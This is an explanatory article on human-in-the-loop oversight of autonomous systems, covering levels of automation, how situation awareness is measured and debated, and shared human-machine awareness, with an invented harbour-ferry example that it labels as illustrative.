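# Humans in the loop of autonomous systems: shared situation awareness, control and accountability

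## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person whose action or approval an automated system needs before it acts. The phrase started among engineers and has spread to weapons policy, laws on artificial intelligence and the small print of chatbots, usually to reassure people that someone is there to stop the machine if it goes wrong. How reassuring that should be depends on the person's role in the machine's work and on what they know when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with technical systems, have studied both questions since at least the 1970s, first with pilots and the operators of undersea robots, later with drivers, and now with people who supervise AI software.

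The loop is a control loop. A control system senses the state of something, interprets the reading, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again to find out what the action did. This closes the loop, because each result informs the next decision. A sailor holding a compass course repeats this loop every few seconds by reading the compass, noticing that the bow has swung to port, turning the wheel, and reading the compass again. If an autopilot replaces the sailor, the loop continues without a person in it.

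Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, think the everyday phrase "out of the loop" probably comes from its use in engineering. One of the earliest uses they found is in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control. The inventor, Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, wrote that "the controller could be left out of the loop" while a computer directed the planes. He was describing something the invention could do, and did not define the term.

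Most real tasks contain several nested loops. Merat and colleagues describe three for driving. The innermost covers steering and speed, over milliseconds to seconds. The next covers manoeuvres such as changing lane, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost covers the choice of route, over minutes to hours. A driver who switches on automatic steering and speed control has left most of the innermost loop but remains in the other two, so whether a human is in the loop depends on which loop is meant.

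### A ferry and its operator

Suppose that a small passenger ferry crosses a harbour with nobody at the helm. Software steers it using cameras and radar, and an operator supervises from a remote operation centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes such a centre as a shore-based control room for monitoring, controlling and supporting autonomous ships, in modes that run from passive monitoring to active remote control. Halfway across, a sailing boat loses the wind and drifts into the ferry's path. The software works out that the ferry should slow down and pass behind it. What happens next depends on where the designers have put the operator:

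- The software displays the manoeuvre and waits. The ferry slows and turns only if the operator approves.
- The software displays the manoeuvre with a countdown of twenty seconds. The ferry goes ahead unless the operator cancels.
- The ferry begins the manoeuvre at once, while the operator watches the video and can stop or redirect it.
- The ferry completes the manoeuvre, and the operator reads about it afterwards in a log.

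An operator who must approve the system's actions before it takes them is a human in the loop. An operator who holds a veto or watches live is a human on the loop, meaning a person who watches a system act on its own and can stop or redirect it. Someone who only reads the log afterwards is outside the loop and can influence only the next crossing.

Approval and veto look much alike on the screen, since both show the same manoeuvre and a button or two, but they differ when the operator does nothing. A ferry that needs approval can't start the manoeuvre while the operator is away, so it needs something safe to do in the meantime. If the operator only has a veto, the ferry goes ahead, and the operator's absence counts as consent.

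"Out of the loop" is more confusing because it can describe either a role or a state of mind. The reader of the log is out of the loop by role. But human factors researchers mostly use the term for a person who no longer follows the system or its surroundings well enough to take over, which can happen to someone in any role. An operator assigned to watch the ferry live who has spent the last four minutes dealing with a different ferry is out of the loop in this second sense, even though the staffing plan places them on the loop.

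### Supervisory control, levels and stages

The ferry is a case of supervisory control. A computer with its own sensors and motors closes the loop by itself for a while, and a person sets its task, monitors it, and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) worked on the idea for remotely operated vehicles and arms in deep water. Divers were reaching the limit of what they could do without serious risk to life, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the job alone, so Sheridan and Verplank studied the practical options in between.

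An experimental arm at MIT from the same period shows the arrangement at its simplest. The operator recorded a program that made the arm grip a nut, give it half a turn and pull. The arm repeated these steps until the pull met less than a set force, which meant the nut was off its thread. The operator didn't need to watch each turn, but could take over at any moment by pulling on the hand control. By then the arm had moved and the hand control had not, so the system needed a separate transition state to realign the two before the operator could steer. A person's understanding of the situation can drift from the real one in much the same way, and it is harder to realign.

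A supervisor's work includes planning the automatic operation and programming the computer as well as monitoring, according to a text from HFES, the professional society for human factors researchers. On that view, even the person who reads the ferry's log supervises the ferry, by changing its instructions before its next trip.

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ladder of ten levels of automation. Later authors have reworded it more than once, and in its usual form it runs like this:

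| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts by itself, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts by itself and informs the person only on request |
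| 9 | Acts by itself and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts by itself and takes no account of the person |

Approval on the ferry is level 5, and the countdown is level 6. Live supervision and the log are both level 7, even though an operator supervising live can still prevent a collision and one reading the log cannot. The scale groups them together because its levels describe what the computer offers, does and reports, but not whether anyone is watching.

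Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recalls that the ladder of automation levels was a response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Critics objected that the ladder gave designers no guidance, which is only partly fair because the 1978 report never set out to give any. Thinking in levels also proved useful in aviation, where pilots, controllers and human factors specialists argued for years over whether operators should stay in the loop or become managers of automation. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, treats this as a false choice and says the real argument is over which level of automation to use.

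A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a higher or lower level, more or less independently of the others.

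On the ferry whose operator approves every manoeuvre, machines acquire nearly all the information, because the operator sees only what the cameras and radar deliver. Software analyses that information and concludes, for example, that a shape is a sailing boat, that it is adrift, and that it will be in the way in ninety seconds. At the choosing stage, the software proposes a manoeuvre and the operator decides. The ferry then carries out the approved manoeuvre without help. Calling this "a level 5 system" describes only the choosing stage and leaves out the other three, which are far more automated.

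The omission can matter a good deal to the operator. If the software mistakes the drifting boat for a mooring buoy, the screen shows a sensible route around a buoy, and the operator approves it. The operator had full authority over the choice of action, but the software had already made the error in its analysis.

Designers could also build the reverse, a ferry whose operator identifies every vessel by eye from raw video and then presses a button to let software choose the evasive route. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task the machine does, based on which stages it covers and how much authority it has in each. This measure clearly ranks two systems only when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. The second ferry is less automated than the first in analysis but more automated in choosing, so ranking them would require a way to weigh one difference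 against the other.

### Controlling and monitoring

Merat and colleagues set out to describe the person, whereas levels and stages of automation describe the machine. Their working group, which came from universities, research institutes, government and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, found early on that its members disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was.

One definition of being in the loop when driving separates physical control from monitoring. A driver is in the loop when they are steering and braking and also monitoring the driving situation, which includes the road and the state of the automation. A driver who has handed over the controls but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even if their hands are on the wheel, so someone daydreaming on a motorway in a car with no automation is out of the loop.

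Monitoring here requires the driver to watch the situation and understand how it will develop. This brings the definition close to situation awareness, the field's term for perceiving what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Monitoring need not take constant effort, since an experienced driver on a familiar road does much of it by habit. Merat and colleagues also treat the three states as regions on a continuum. For instance, an automated steering system that pushes back against the driver's hands keeps the driver partly in the steering loop even while it steers.

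The ferry operator who approves each manoeuvre is in the loop in the common sense of the phrase, because the manoeuvre cannot start without them. By the driving definition, however, they are on the loop at best, since they never touch the controls, and they are out of it if they approve out of habit without looking. Both descriptions are partly right, because the first covers what the system requires of the operator and the second covers what the operator is doing. A designer can make the software require approval, but can only encourage the operator to pay attention.

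Designers sometimes deliberately take the person out of the loop. In some automated vehicles, the driver may read or work and need only respond when the car requests it. Merat and colleagues hold that if the manufacturer never asked the driver to supervise the system, a crash that the system causes is not a human factors problem. They caution that the driver may still have to monitor such a system if it works less well in practice than in theory.

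### Where the phrase comes from

Some of the confusion about "human in the loop" comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's term to three separate lineages. In aviation, the person is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person must authorise a consequential action. Human Rights Watch used these terms in 2012 when it sorted weapons by whether a human has to start an attack, can abort one, or has no part in it. In machine learning, the person supplies labels, corrections or ratings that developers use to train a model further. In this training loop, nothing has to depend on the person's vigilance at any given moment.

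The person in the loop needs different qualities in each of these traditions. In weapons policy they need the authority to decide, in aviation they need to be competent and paying attention, and in data labelling they only need to give the right answer. A person using an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction between them, may fill all three roles when they respond to a single dialogue box. They are meant to catch the agent's mistakes, their click authorises its next step, and the developer may use the click as training data.

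### Authority, means, time and knowledge

Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" suggests that it does, partly because it does not distinguish between four things a person needs to control a system: the authority to intervene, a working means of intervening, enough time, and the knowledge of when to intervene.

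Rules determine whether the ferry's operator has the authority to stop the vessel without first asking a manager. Engineers provide the means to stop it, in this case a stop button and a radio link that carries its signal across the harbour. Neither is trivial, but an organisation can put the authority in writing and test the button every morning.

An operator may have little time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of hazard detection for autonomous vessels, cites survey results from conventional merchant ships in which responding and recovering awareness can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. Hazardous situations also left several minutes to act, though this varied widely. If the two times are about equal, the operator may sometimes have none to spare. At six knots the ferry covers about 185 metres every minute. An operator already at a desk on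 shore doesn't have to walk to the controls but may have more to catch up on, so the survey results apply only loosely. The study proposes that the vessel drop into a safe, reduced mode of operation to give the operator time to work out what is going on.

A person can lack the knowledge of when to intervene while having the other three. In 2018 one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver behind the wheel was responsible for taking over and had the brake pedal within reach, but she did not intervene. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) attributes this to her being occupied with her phone and unaware of the pedestrian crossing the road.

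An operator can be looking straight at the screen and still not realize that it is time to intervene. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes four ways an incident on a remotely supervised ship can unfold. In three of them, the system detects the problem and alerts the operator, who approves its solution, rejects the solution and takes manual control, or takes manual control because the system has no solution to offer. In the fourth, only the operator detects the problem. Having a person there is most valuable in this case, because the system has missed the problem altogether. But no alarm prompts the operator to act, so even one with full authority, a tested stop button and five minutes to respond can fail to intervene.

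## What must the person know, and how is that measured?

To know when to intervene, the ferry's operator has to keep track of both the harbour and the software that is steering. This knowledge is called situation awareness, and most human factors researchers use the definition that Mica Endsley, an engineer in the field, gave in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, sets out its three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future.

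When the software mistakes the drifting sailing boat for a mooring buoy, an operator with full awareness would know all of this:

| Level | About the harbour | About the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | A sailing boat lies 280 metres ahead with slack sails | The screen labels it a mooring buoy |
| 2. Comprehension | The boat is adrift and can't get out of the way | The software has planned a route around something that stays put |
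| 3. Projection | The boat will drift into the ferry's path within ninety seconds | The ferry will keep its speed and steer towards the same patch of water |

An operator who knows only the harbour column sees a helpless boat, assumes the ferry will slow down for it, and waits. A competent sailor could easily make this mistake, because a competent sailor would slow down.

The "volume of time and space" keeps the definition from requiring that the operator know everything. A yacht leaving a marina two kilometres away is outside it. The operator's job determines what falls inside, and the National Academies point to established methods for working out what a role requires at each level. Researchers have used these methods in military aviation and in command and control. Sarter and Woods, quoted in Carsten and Vanderhaegen's (2015) editorial *Situation awareness*, thought it futile to look for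 the most important contents of awareness because the significance of any piece of data depends on its context. Their objection seems right for awareness in general, but less of a problem for one operator on one crossing.

Situation awareness covers the present moment and the next few minutes, while a mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works. An operator's mental model might include knowing that the software tends to confuse small stationary boats with buoys, and their situation awareness includes knowing that it has just done so.

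The two depend on each other. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley describes how people use mental models to decide where to look, to combine what they see, and to predict what comes next. An operator who knows about the confusion with buoys checks the label on any small object, while one who doesn't may accept the label without checking it. Endsley argues that AI makes a good mental model harder to acquire, because a system trained on data has no readable rules and may change as it learns. A software update could make the operator's knowledge of the system's weaknesses out of date.

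### Freezing the simulation

Researchers can't observe what an operator knows, so they ask the operator questions. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While the operator works in a simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation at moments the operator can't predict, blanks the screens, asks questions about what was going on, and then resumes the simulation. Afterwards the researcher scores each answer against the simulator's record or the answers of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

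Here is one freeze for the ferry, with invented questions and answers as an illustration:

| Question | Level | Operator's answer | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far away is the nearest vessel? | 1 | About 300 metres | 280 metres | 1 |
| How many vessels are within 500 metres? | 1 | Three | Three | 1 |
| What label does the software give the object ahead? | 1 | Sailing boat | Mooring buoy | 0 |
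| Which vessel is unable to manoeuvre? | 2 | The sailing boat | The sailing boat | 1 |
| Which vessel poses the greatest risk? | 2 | The sailing boat | The sailing boat | 1 |
| Does the planned route allow for its drift? | 2 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Where will it be in ninety seconds? | 3 | In the ferry's path | In the ferry's path | 1 |
| What will the ferry do if nobody intervenes? | 3 | Slow down | Keep its speed | 0 |

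The operator gets five out of eight, or 63%, with two out of three for perception, two out of three for comprehension and one out of two for projection. These scores don't show that all five correct answers concern the harbour and all three wrong ones concern the software. The operator understands the harbour very well but will probably let the ferry hit the boat because of the gaps in their knowledge of the software. A designer who saw only the total might add a better camera, when the screen needed a more prominent label.

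One freeze proves very little, so a real study would use many freezes and many operators, usually to compare two screens or two kinds of training. The researcher has to ask about a wide range of topics, at different points in the crossing, or operators will learn what to memorise.

### Asking during the task, or afterwards

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The researcher signals that a question is ready, and the operator accepts it when they have a moment. The researcher then asks, for instance, whether the sailing boat will pass ahead of the ferry or behind it, and records the answer and how long it took. The delay before accepting roughly measures workload. The time taken to answer indicates awareness, on the theory that an operator who is following events will know the answer or know where to look for it.

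Asking questions while the operator can still see the screen is closer to real work, where people can look at a screen instead of having to remember it. But a busy operator can delay answering until things calm down, so the researcher may never find out what the operator knew at the worst moment. The question also draws the operator's attention to the boat.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of direct, objective measures of SA* (Endsley, 2021) pooled 243 studies to compare SAGAT and SPAM. Where theory predicted a difference in awareness, such as between better and worse displays, SAGAT detected it in 94% of the studies that followed its procedure properly, and SPAM in 64%. SPAM also interfered with performance or workload in six of the fifteen studies that checked, while none of eleven SAGAT studies found such an effect. However, Endsley invented SAGAT, and other researchers have criticised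 her way of counting. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, also favoured SAGAT, which had the most extensive support of the 38 tools it covered. Most of those tools had little evidence behind them. The review also raised the practical objection that SAGAT requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real harbour.

The cheapest method is to ask people how aware they think they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, the operator finishes the task and then rates ten items in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how much attention the operator had available, and Understanding covers how much good information they had and how familiar the situation was. The overall score is:

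Awareness = Understanding + Supply − Demand

None of the ten items has a right answer, so an operator who was wrong about the boat, the label and the ferry's next move can still rate their own understanding highly, and the procedure would not reveal the error.

Researchers also use eye trackers, which work continuously and don't interrupt the operator, but mostly measure perception. A tracker can show that the operator's gaze rested on the word "buoy" for two seconds, but not whether they realised that the word was wrong.

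### People judge their own awareness badly

Self-ratings of awareness are easy to collect, but they mostly don't match the answers people give when someone checks. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites her earlier review of 37 studies, which found very poor correlation between objective and subjective measures of awareness. She gives several reasons why people often "do not know what they do not know". They get little feedback on what they missed, some overestimate their abilities, and people with a poor mental model can't see its gaps. Good outcomes also mislead them, because an operator who wasn't following the situation will usually get across the harbour safely anyway.

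Endsley's example from driving is a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues of Tesla drivers who used Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, but 45% reported more complacency, 21% relying on it too much, and 15% mind-wandering and driving while tired. Endsley sees the drivers' belief as directly contradicting the effects they described.

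The percentages alone don't establish that, because the 46% and the 45% could be mostly different people, and nobody tested what any of them knew about the road. Endsley also suggests that both reports could be true if awareness becomes more variable under Autopilot. A driver who doesn't have to steer has more chance to look around, but at other times looks at nothing in particular. If drivers remember the times when they were more aware but not what they missed at other times, they will report an improvement.

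The errors matter because people use their sense of their own awareness to decide what to do next. Someone who has lost track without realising it has no reason to slow down, look around and ask questions, as they would if they knew. The same problem arises when people check the work of AI agents.

Yet researchers still use self-ratings to test new interfaces. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and drone. After about ten seconds of calm, up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were monitoring. These vehicles could come from eight positions around the car, or from fourteen positions at three heights around the drone. Participants followed events on camera feeds, through a vest that indicated each hazard's position by where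 it vibrated, or through both. After each trial they filled in SART and a workload questionnaire.

With cameras alone, the average SART score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Wang and colleagues conclude that people monitoring the drone had lower awareness, and attribute this to higher demand and reduced understanding. Higher Demand lowered the drone's average score by 5.6 points relative to the car's, lower Understanding lowered it by another 2.1, and higher Supply raised it by 2.4. Without the Demand items, the two scores would be almost equal. Most of the reported loss of awareness therefore reflects people rating the drone scene as more complicated, as the experimenters had designed it to be.

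Subtracting demand also makes it hard to study how workload affects awareness, because a harder task lowers the SART score by definition. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) treated the two as separate and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Wang and colleagues report that workload rose and fell with SART's Demand ratings in all six of their conditions, but cite evidence that SART and the workload questionnaire partly measure the same thing.

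Their result for the vest is harder to interpret. When people monitored the drone with the vest alone, their average rating was 21.5, well above the 16.0 for cameras alone. People with blank screens may really have known more, because the vest indicated where each hazard was, while those using the cameras had to find it themselves. Or they may just have felt surer of themselves. Participants also said aloud how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they came. Scoring those reports against the simulator would have shown what they knew, but the published results contain only the ratings.

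Wang and colleagues chose SART because their trials were too short to freeze without spoiling them. The ratings are decent evidence that the vest made the task feel more manageable without increasing workload. To test whether it would help a ferry operator notice the right boat, a researcher would have to ask questions that have correct answers.

### Does awareness predict performance?

A measure of awareness is of little use to a designer unless people who score well on it also perform better at their jobs. The National Academies call awareness critical to performance. They cite Endsley's 2021 review, in which 47 studies from fields including military operations and aviation showed that awareness predicted performance.

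That count is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined the papers in Endsley's review, which first appeared online in 2019. Endsley had given a paper full marks if it contained at least one statistically significant link between awareness and performance, however many non-significant ones it also contained. Most papers tested several. Bakdash and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule on the typical study, which had 24 participants and three tests. If awareness and performance are moderately related, a single test has about a 41% chance of finding a significant link. The chance that at least one test will find one is about 79% with three tests and close to 100% with ten.

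Estimates of the link's size had a similar problem. The link is measured as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. Endsley's averages left out the non-significant results and came to about 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 results that 38 of the papers had reported in detail, and got 0.29. Even this may be too high, because the papers had mentioned or clearly tested for another 139 results without reporting them in detail.

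Endsley justified the selection by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to all performance. This is sensible, since an operator's knowledge of the ferry's battery level is unlikely to predict whether they avoid a sailing boat. But a researcher has to decide which knowledge is relevant before seeing the results. If knowledge counts as relevant only when it correlates significantly with performance, the review can only confirm that awareness matters.

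*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash and colleagues, 2021) systematically reviewed 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. In some tasks, people who know more do much better, while in others it makes no difference or even goes with doing slightly worse. The newest synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more favorable. It combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, and describes the link with performance as moderate and positive.

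Yuan and colleagues also looked at seven factors that awareness might depend on, and found that the type of task had the strongest association with it. Six other variables partly explained why these associations differed between studies. They do not explain why awareness predicts performance well in one task and badly in another, which is a more pressing question for designers.

The correlation between awareness and performance is likely to be modest. An operator may understand what is about to happen but lack the time to prevent it, or understand nothing and be lucky. The researcher may also have asked about the wrong things. Automation probably weakens the correlation further. On most crossings the software handles every boat correctly, so an attentive operator and a distracted one have the same perfect record. Their awareness makes a difference only on the rare crossing when the software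 is wrong, and an average over many crossings will hardly show it.

The evidence supports a real but unreliable link between situation awareness and performance. Bakdash and colleagues warn that efforts to improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A company that installs a new display because it raised SAGAT scores should also test whether operators stop the ferry more often when they need to.

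### Explanation or relabelling?

Some researchers think the concept itself is the problem. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted it as a description of a phenomenon. People do sometimes lose track of what is going on, and naming this encourages researchers to look for causes in the system's design. He objected to treating awareness as a cause, which he called a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". The explanation is circular if an investigator says that an operator failed to stop the ferry because they had lost situation awareness, then cites the failure to stop as evidence of that loss. The collision remains unexplained.

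Dekker and Hollnagel extended the charge in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). A folk model is a common-sense account of the mind that passes for a scientific one. Their main example was complacency, the reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable so far, but critics and defenders alike have taken the argument to cover situation awareness. They made three complaints about such models:

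- They substitute one label for another. "The operator was complacent" sounds like a finding, but it does not break the failure down into anything more specific that a researcher could measure.
- No evidence can count against them. If the operator missed the boat, they had lost awareness. If they saw it and still did nothing, an investigator can say that they failed to comprehend it or to project its course.
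- People stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on observable behavior. On the ferry, that would mean recording when the operator opened the camera view, how long they looked at the label and when they reached for the stop button.

Dekker later added a moral objection. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), he argued that researchers cannot treat the term as a harmless technical convenience when investigators and courts use it against people. In 2006, a regional airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people, including the captain. American investigators attributed the crash partly to a loss of situation awareness. Dekker sees the phrase as part of a culture that blames individuals and overlooks flaws in the system around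 them.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism from Dekker and Hollnagel, citing a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts, and that the measurements can be refuted because they may fail to predict anything.

This answers the charge of circularity wherever awareness is measured separately from the outcome. In the illustrated freeze, the researcher knows that the operator expects the ferry to slow down before anyone knows how the crossing will end. If operators with that false belief stop the ferry just as often as the others, the explanation fails. But the reply also makes the concept's value depend on how well it predicts outcomes, and the later evidence for that is only modest. This dependence also explains why Bakdash and colleagues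 objected so strongly to leaving out the non-significant results, which would reintroduce the circularity through the statistics.

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley replied that the criticisms rest on misreadings of her model. In the debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduced the same year, she also rejected the suggestion that the concept implies blaming the operator. She regards it as a way to diagnose faulty design, and it can serve that purpose. In the ferry example, all three wrong answers point to a screen that did not make the software's mistake obvious, which a designer could fix without judging the operator.

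Investigators cannot freeze an accident to question the crew. Before the crash at Lexington, nobody asked the crew which runway they thought they were on and compared the answer with their actual position. Investigators have to work backwards from recordings, instrument data and the wreckage, already knowing the outcome. They can still fairly describe what they find as "loss of situation awareness", provided they have evidence, apart from the crash itself, of what the crew believed. They then have to explain why the crew believed it.

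## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share awareness?

When the researcher froze the ferry simulation, only the operator had to answer questions. The software had its own values for most of the things the questions covered, and steered by them. If the operator's understanding differs from those values, the operator may wait for a manoeuvre that never comes. Researchers who study people working with machines therefore want to find out both what the operator knows and how it compares with the software's data.

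The idea of shared awareness comes from research on human crews. In 1995, Endsley defined team situation awareness (SA) as the degree to which each member has the awareness that their own job requires. Shared SA is narrower. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, define it as the degree to which team members have "the same SA on shared SA requirements", which are the things that more than one member needs to know.

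Endsley and Jones give the example of the two-person crew of an F-15E fighter. The pilot flies and the weapons officer releases the bombs, and both need to know where the target is relative to the aircraft. If their understanding of this differs, the bombs may fall at the wrong moment. The pilot also needs to know when the weapons officer is about to release the bombs, or may not be ready to steer clear of the explosion. But each knows a great deal that is no use to the other, and Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail would only create noise.

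On the ferry, the software needs the exact angle of the rudder many times a second, but the operator does not. The operator needs to know that a passenger has collapsed and an ambulance is on its way to the pier, which does not affect how the software tracks other vessels. Both need to predict where the sailing boat will be in ninety seconds. Shared awareness covers only the facts that both need. The operator's information could match the software's on all of these facts, and team awareness would still be poor if the operator had not noticed the passenger.

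### Four ways to agree or disagree

Endsley and Jones sort shared items into four cases. Both parties can be right, one can be right and the other wrong, both can be wrong in the same way, or both can be wrong in different ways. They can't both be right and still differ, because each item has one true answer.

Here is the earlier freeze again, with the software's data beside the operator's answers. The details are again invented, and the list contains only things that both need. A sandbank has shifted since the harbour's last survey, so the chart they both use is out of date.

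| Shared item | Truth | Operator | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the object ahead | 280 metres | About 300 metres | 280 metres | Both right |
| Speed of the ferry | 6 knots | 6 knots | 6 knots | Both right |
| Direction of the tide | West | West | West | Both right |
| What the object is | Sailing boat | Sailing boat | Mooring buoy | One right |
| Where it will be in ninety seconds | In the ferry's path | In the ferry's path | Where it is now | One right |
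| What the ferry will do if nobody intervenes | Keep its speed | Slow down | Keep its speed | One right |
| Time the operator needs to take over | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | Both wrong, differently |
| Depth of water to the east | 2 metres | 4 metres | 4 metres | Both wrong, same way |

The operator and the software agree on four items out of eight, but both are wrong about one of the four, the depth. Jones and Endsley (2002) called this case shared but inaccurate awareness. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009), however, counts awareness as shared only if it is also accurate, which would lower the ferry's score from four to three.

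Saner and colleagues also wanted to penalise false additions. An operator who names all three nearby vessels and two that don't exist has missed nothing, but has a worse picture than one who names only the three. After applying their methods to seventeen military trainees in a rescue exercise, they concluded that scores that ignore such errors overstate awareness. They had expected people close to the exercise's central coordinating team to share the most awareness, but found the reverse.

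Now suppose the operator reads the label on the screen and accepts it. The operator then believes the object is a mooring buoy that will stay where it is, no longer expects the ferry to slow down, and adopts the ten-second takeover time shown on the screen. Agreement rises from four items to all eight. The stricter score also rises, from three to four, because the operator is now right about what the ferry will do. Sharing has improved by both measures, but the operator's own accuracy has fallen from five items to four, and the operator, who alone knew about the sailing boat, now takes it for a buoy.

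Endsley and Jones consider a shared error the most dangerous of the four cases, because there is no disagreement to notice. In the first version, the operator expects the ferry to slow down, sees that it hasn't, and may look for the reason. In the second, the ferry does what the operator expects. A crew that shares an error may keep its false picture until something outside the team contradicts it, such as a warning about an unexpected mountain in an aircraft's path or, in the ferry's case, a blast from the boat's horn.

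Shared errors become more common when one party gets its information from the other. If the operator and the software each independently misidentify one object in ten, both will be wrong about one in a hundred. If the operator copies the software's label half the time, that rises to about five or six in a hundred. An operator on shore, who sees the harbour only through the ferry's sensors, can never be fully independent.

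Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, measured agreement and accuracy separately. Sixteen F/A-18 pilots flew simulated missions in flights of four. After watching replays at the debriefing, they rated from 1 to 3 how accurate their awareness had been and how closely it had matched the others'. For projection, average similarity was 2.43 in engagements that went well and 1.87 in those that went badly, while average accuracy was 2.51 and 1.88 respectively. Mansikka and colleagues suggest that a flight whose members agree on an error may not realise that they need to talk.

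That is plausible, but accuracy and similarity rose and fell together across the 58 engagements, so Mansikka and colleagues could not establish whether it is worse for a team to make the same mistake or different ones. The ratings also partly reflect whether the engagement was won or lost, which is the circularity that Flach objected to. The lowest score on each scale meant that the error had significantly harmed the pilot's or the flight's decisions, and the pilots gave the scores after they had experienced the result.

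### What the person and the machine each need to represent

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) names three kinds of awareness that people and AI systems need to work together: taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. On the ferry, taskwork awareness would cover the harbour and the route, agent awareness would cover what the software is doing and how well, and teamwork awareness would cover who is responsible for what.

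The National Academies divide up the same ground by asking what each party needs a model of. Their answer is the task, the teammate and oneself, and it applies to the machine as well as the person:

| Model of | What the operator should know | What the software should have in its data |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The ferry is about to pass an object ahead | The operator has already warned harbour control |
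| The teammate | The software tends to confuse small, still boats with buoys | The operator is busy with a different ferry |
| Oneself | "I haven't looked at this crossing for four minutes" | The label "buoy" rests on a weak radar echo |

A machine's model of itself, in this sense, is a running record of its performance and limits. The National Academies add that it does not imply consciousness. Software can use this record to detect when a label it has assigned is doubtful and request help before the ferry reaches the boat.

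The first row also includes who is steering, which used to be part of a mental model. If the software always steers, the operator learns this once. If control passes back and forth during a crossing, the operator and the software both have to track who is steering at any moment. The National Academies expect more and more systems to work like this, which would add to what both parties need to keep up to date.

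People and machines have different evidence. The ferry's radar measures the distance to the boat far better than the operator can judge it from a video image. The operator sees the slack sails and a man on deck waving both arms, and knows what they mean. Better sensors might close part of this gap, but a difference in concepts is harder to fix. If the software sorts objects into vessels under way, moored vessels and buoys, it has no category for a vessel that is adrift. The operator could know that the boat is adrift but have no way to enter that information into the system.

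*Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) describes two further sources of mismatch. People often don't know which inputs a machine is using, so they can't predict how it will respond. And if the machine's output feeds the display everyone relies on, people won't see whatever its algorithms filter out.

### How a machine could model its operator

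The teammate row is harder for the software to satisfy than for the operator. An operator can learn the software's habits from experience or a manual, but the software has to estimate the operator's state of mind from signals such as which camera view is open, where the operator is looking and when they last touched the controls.

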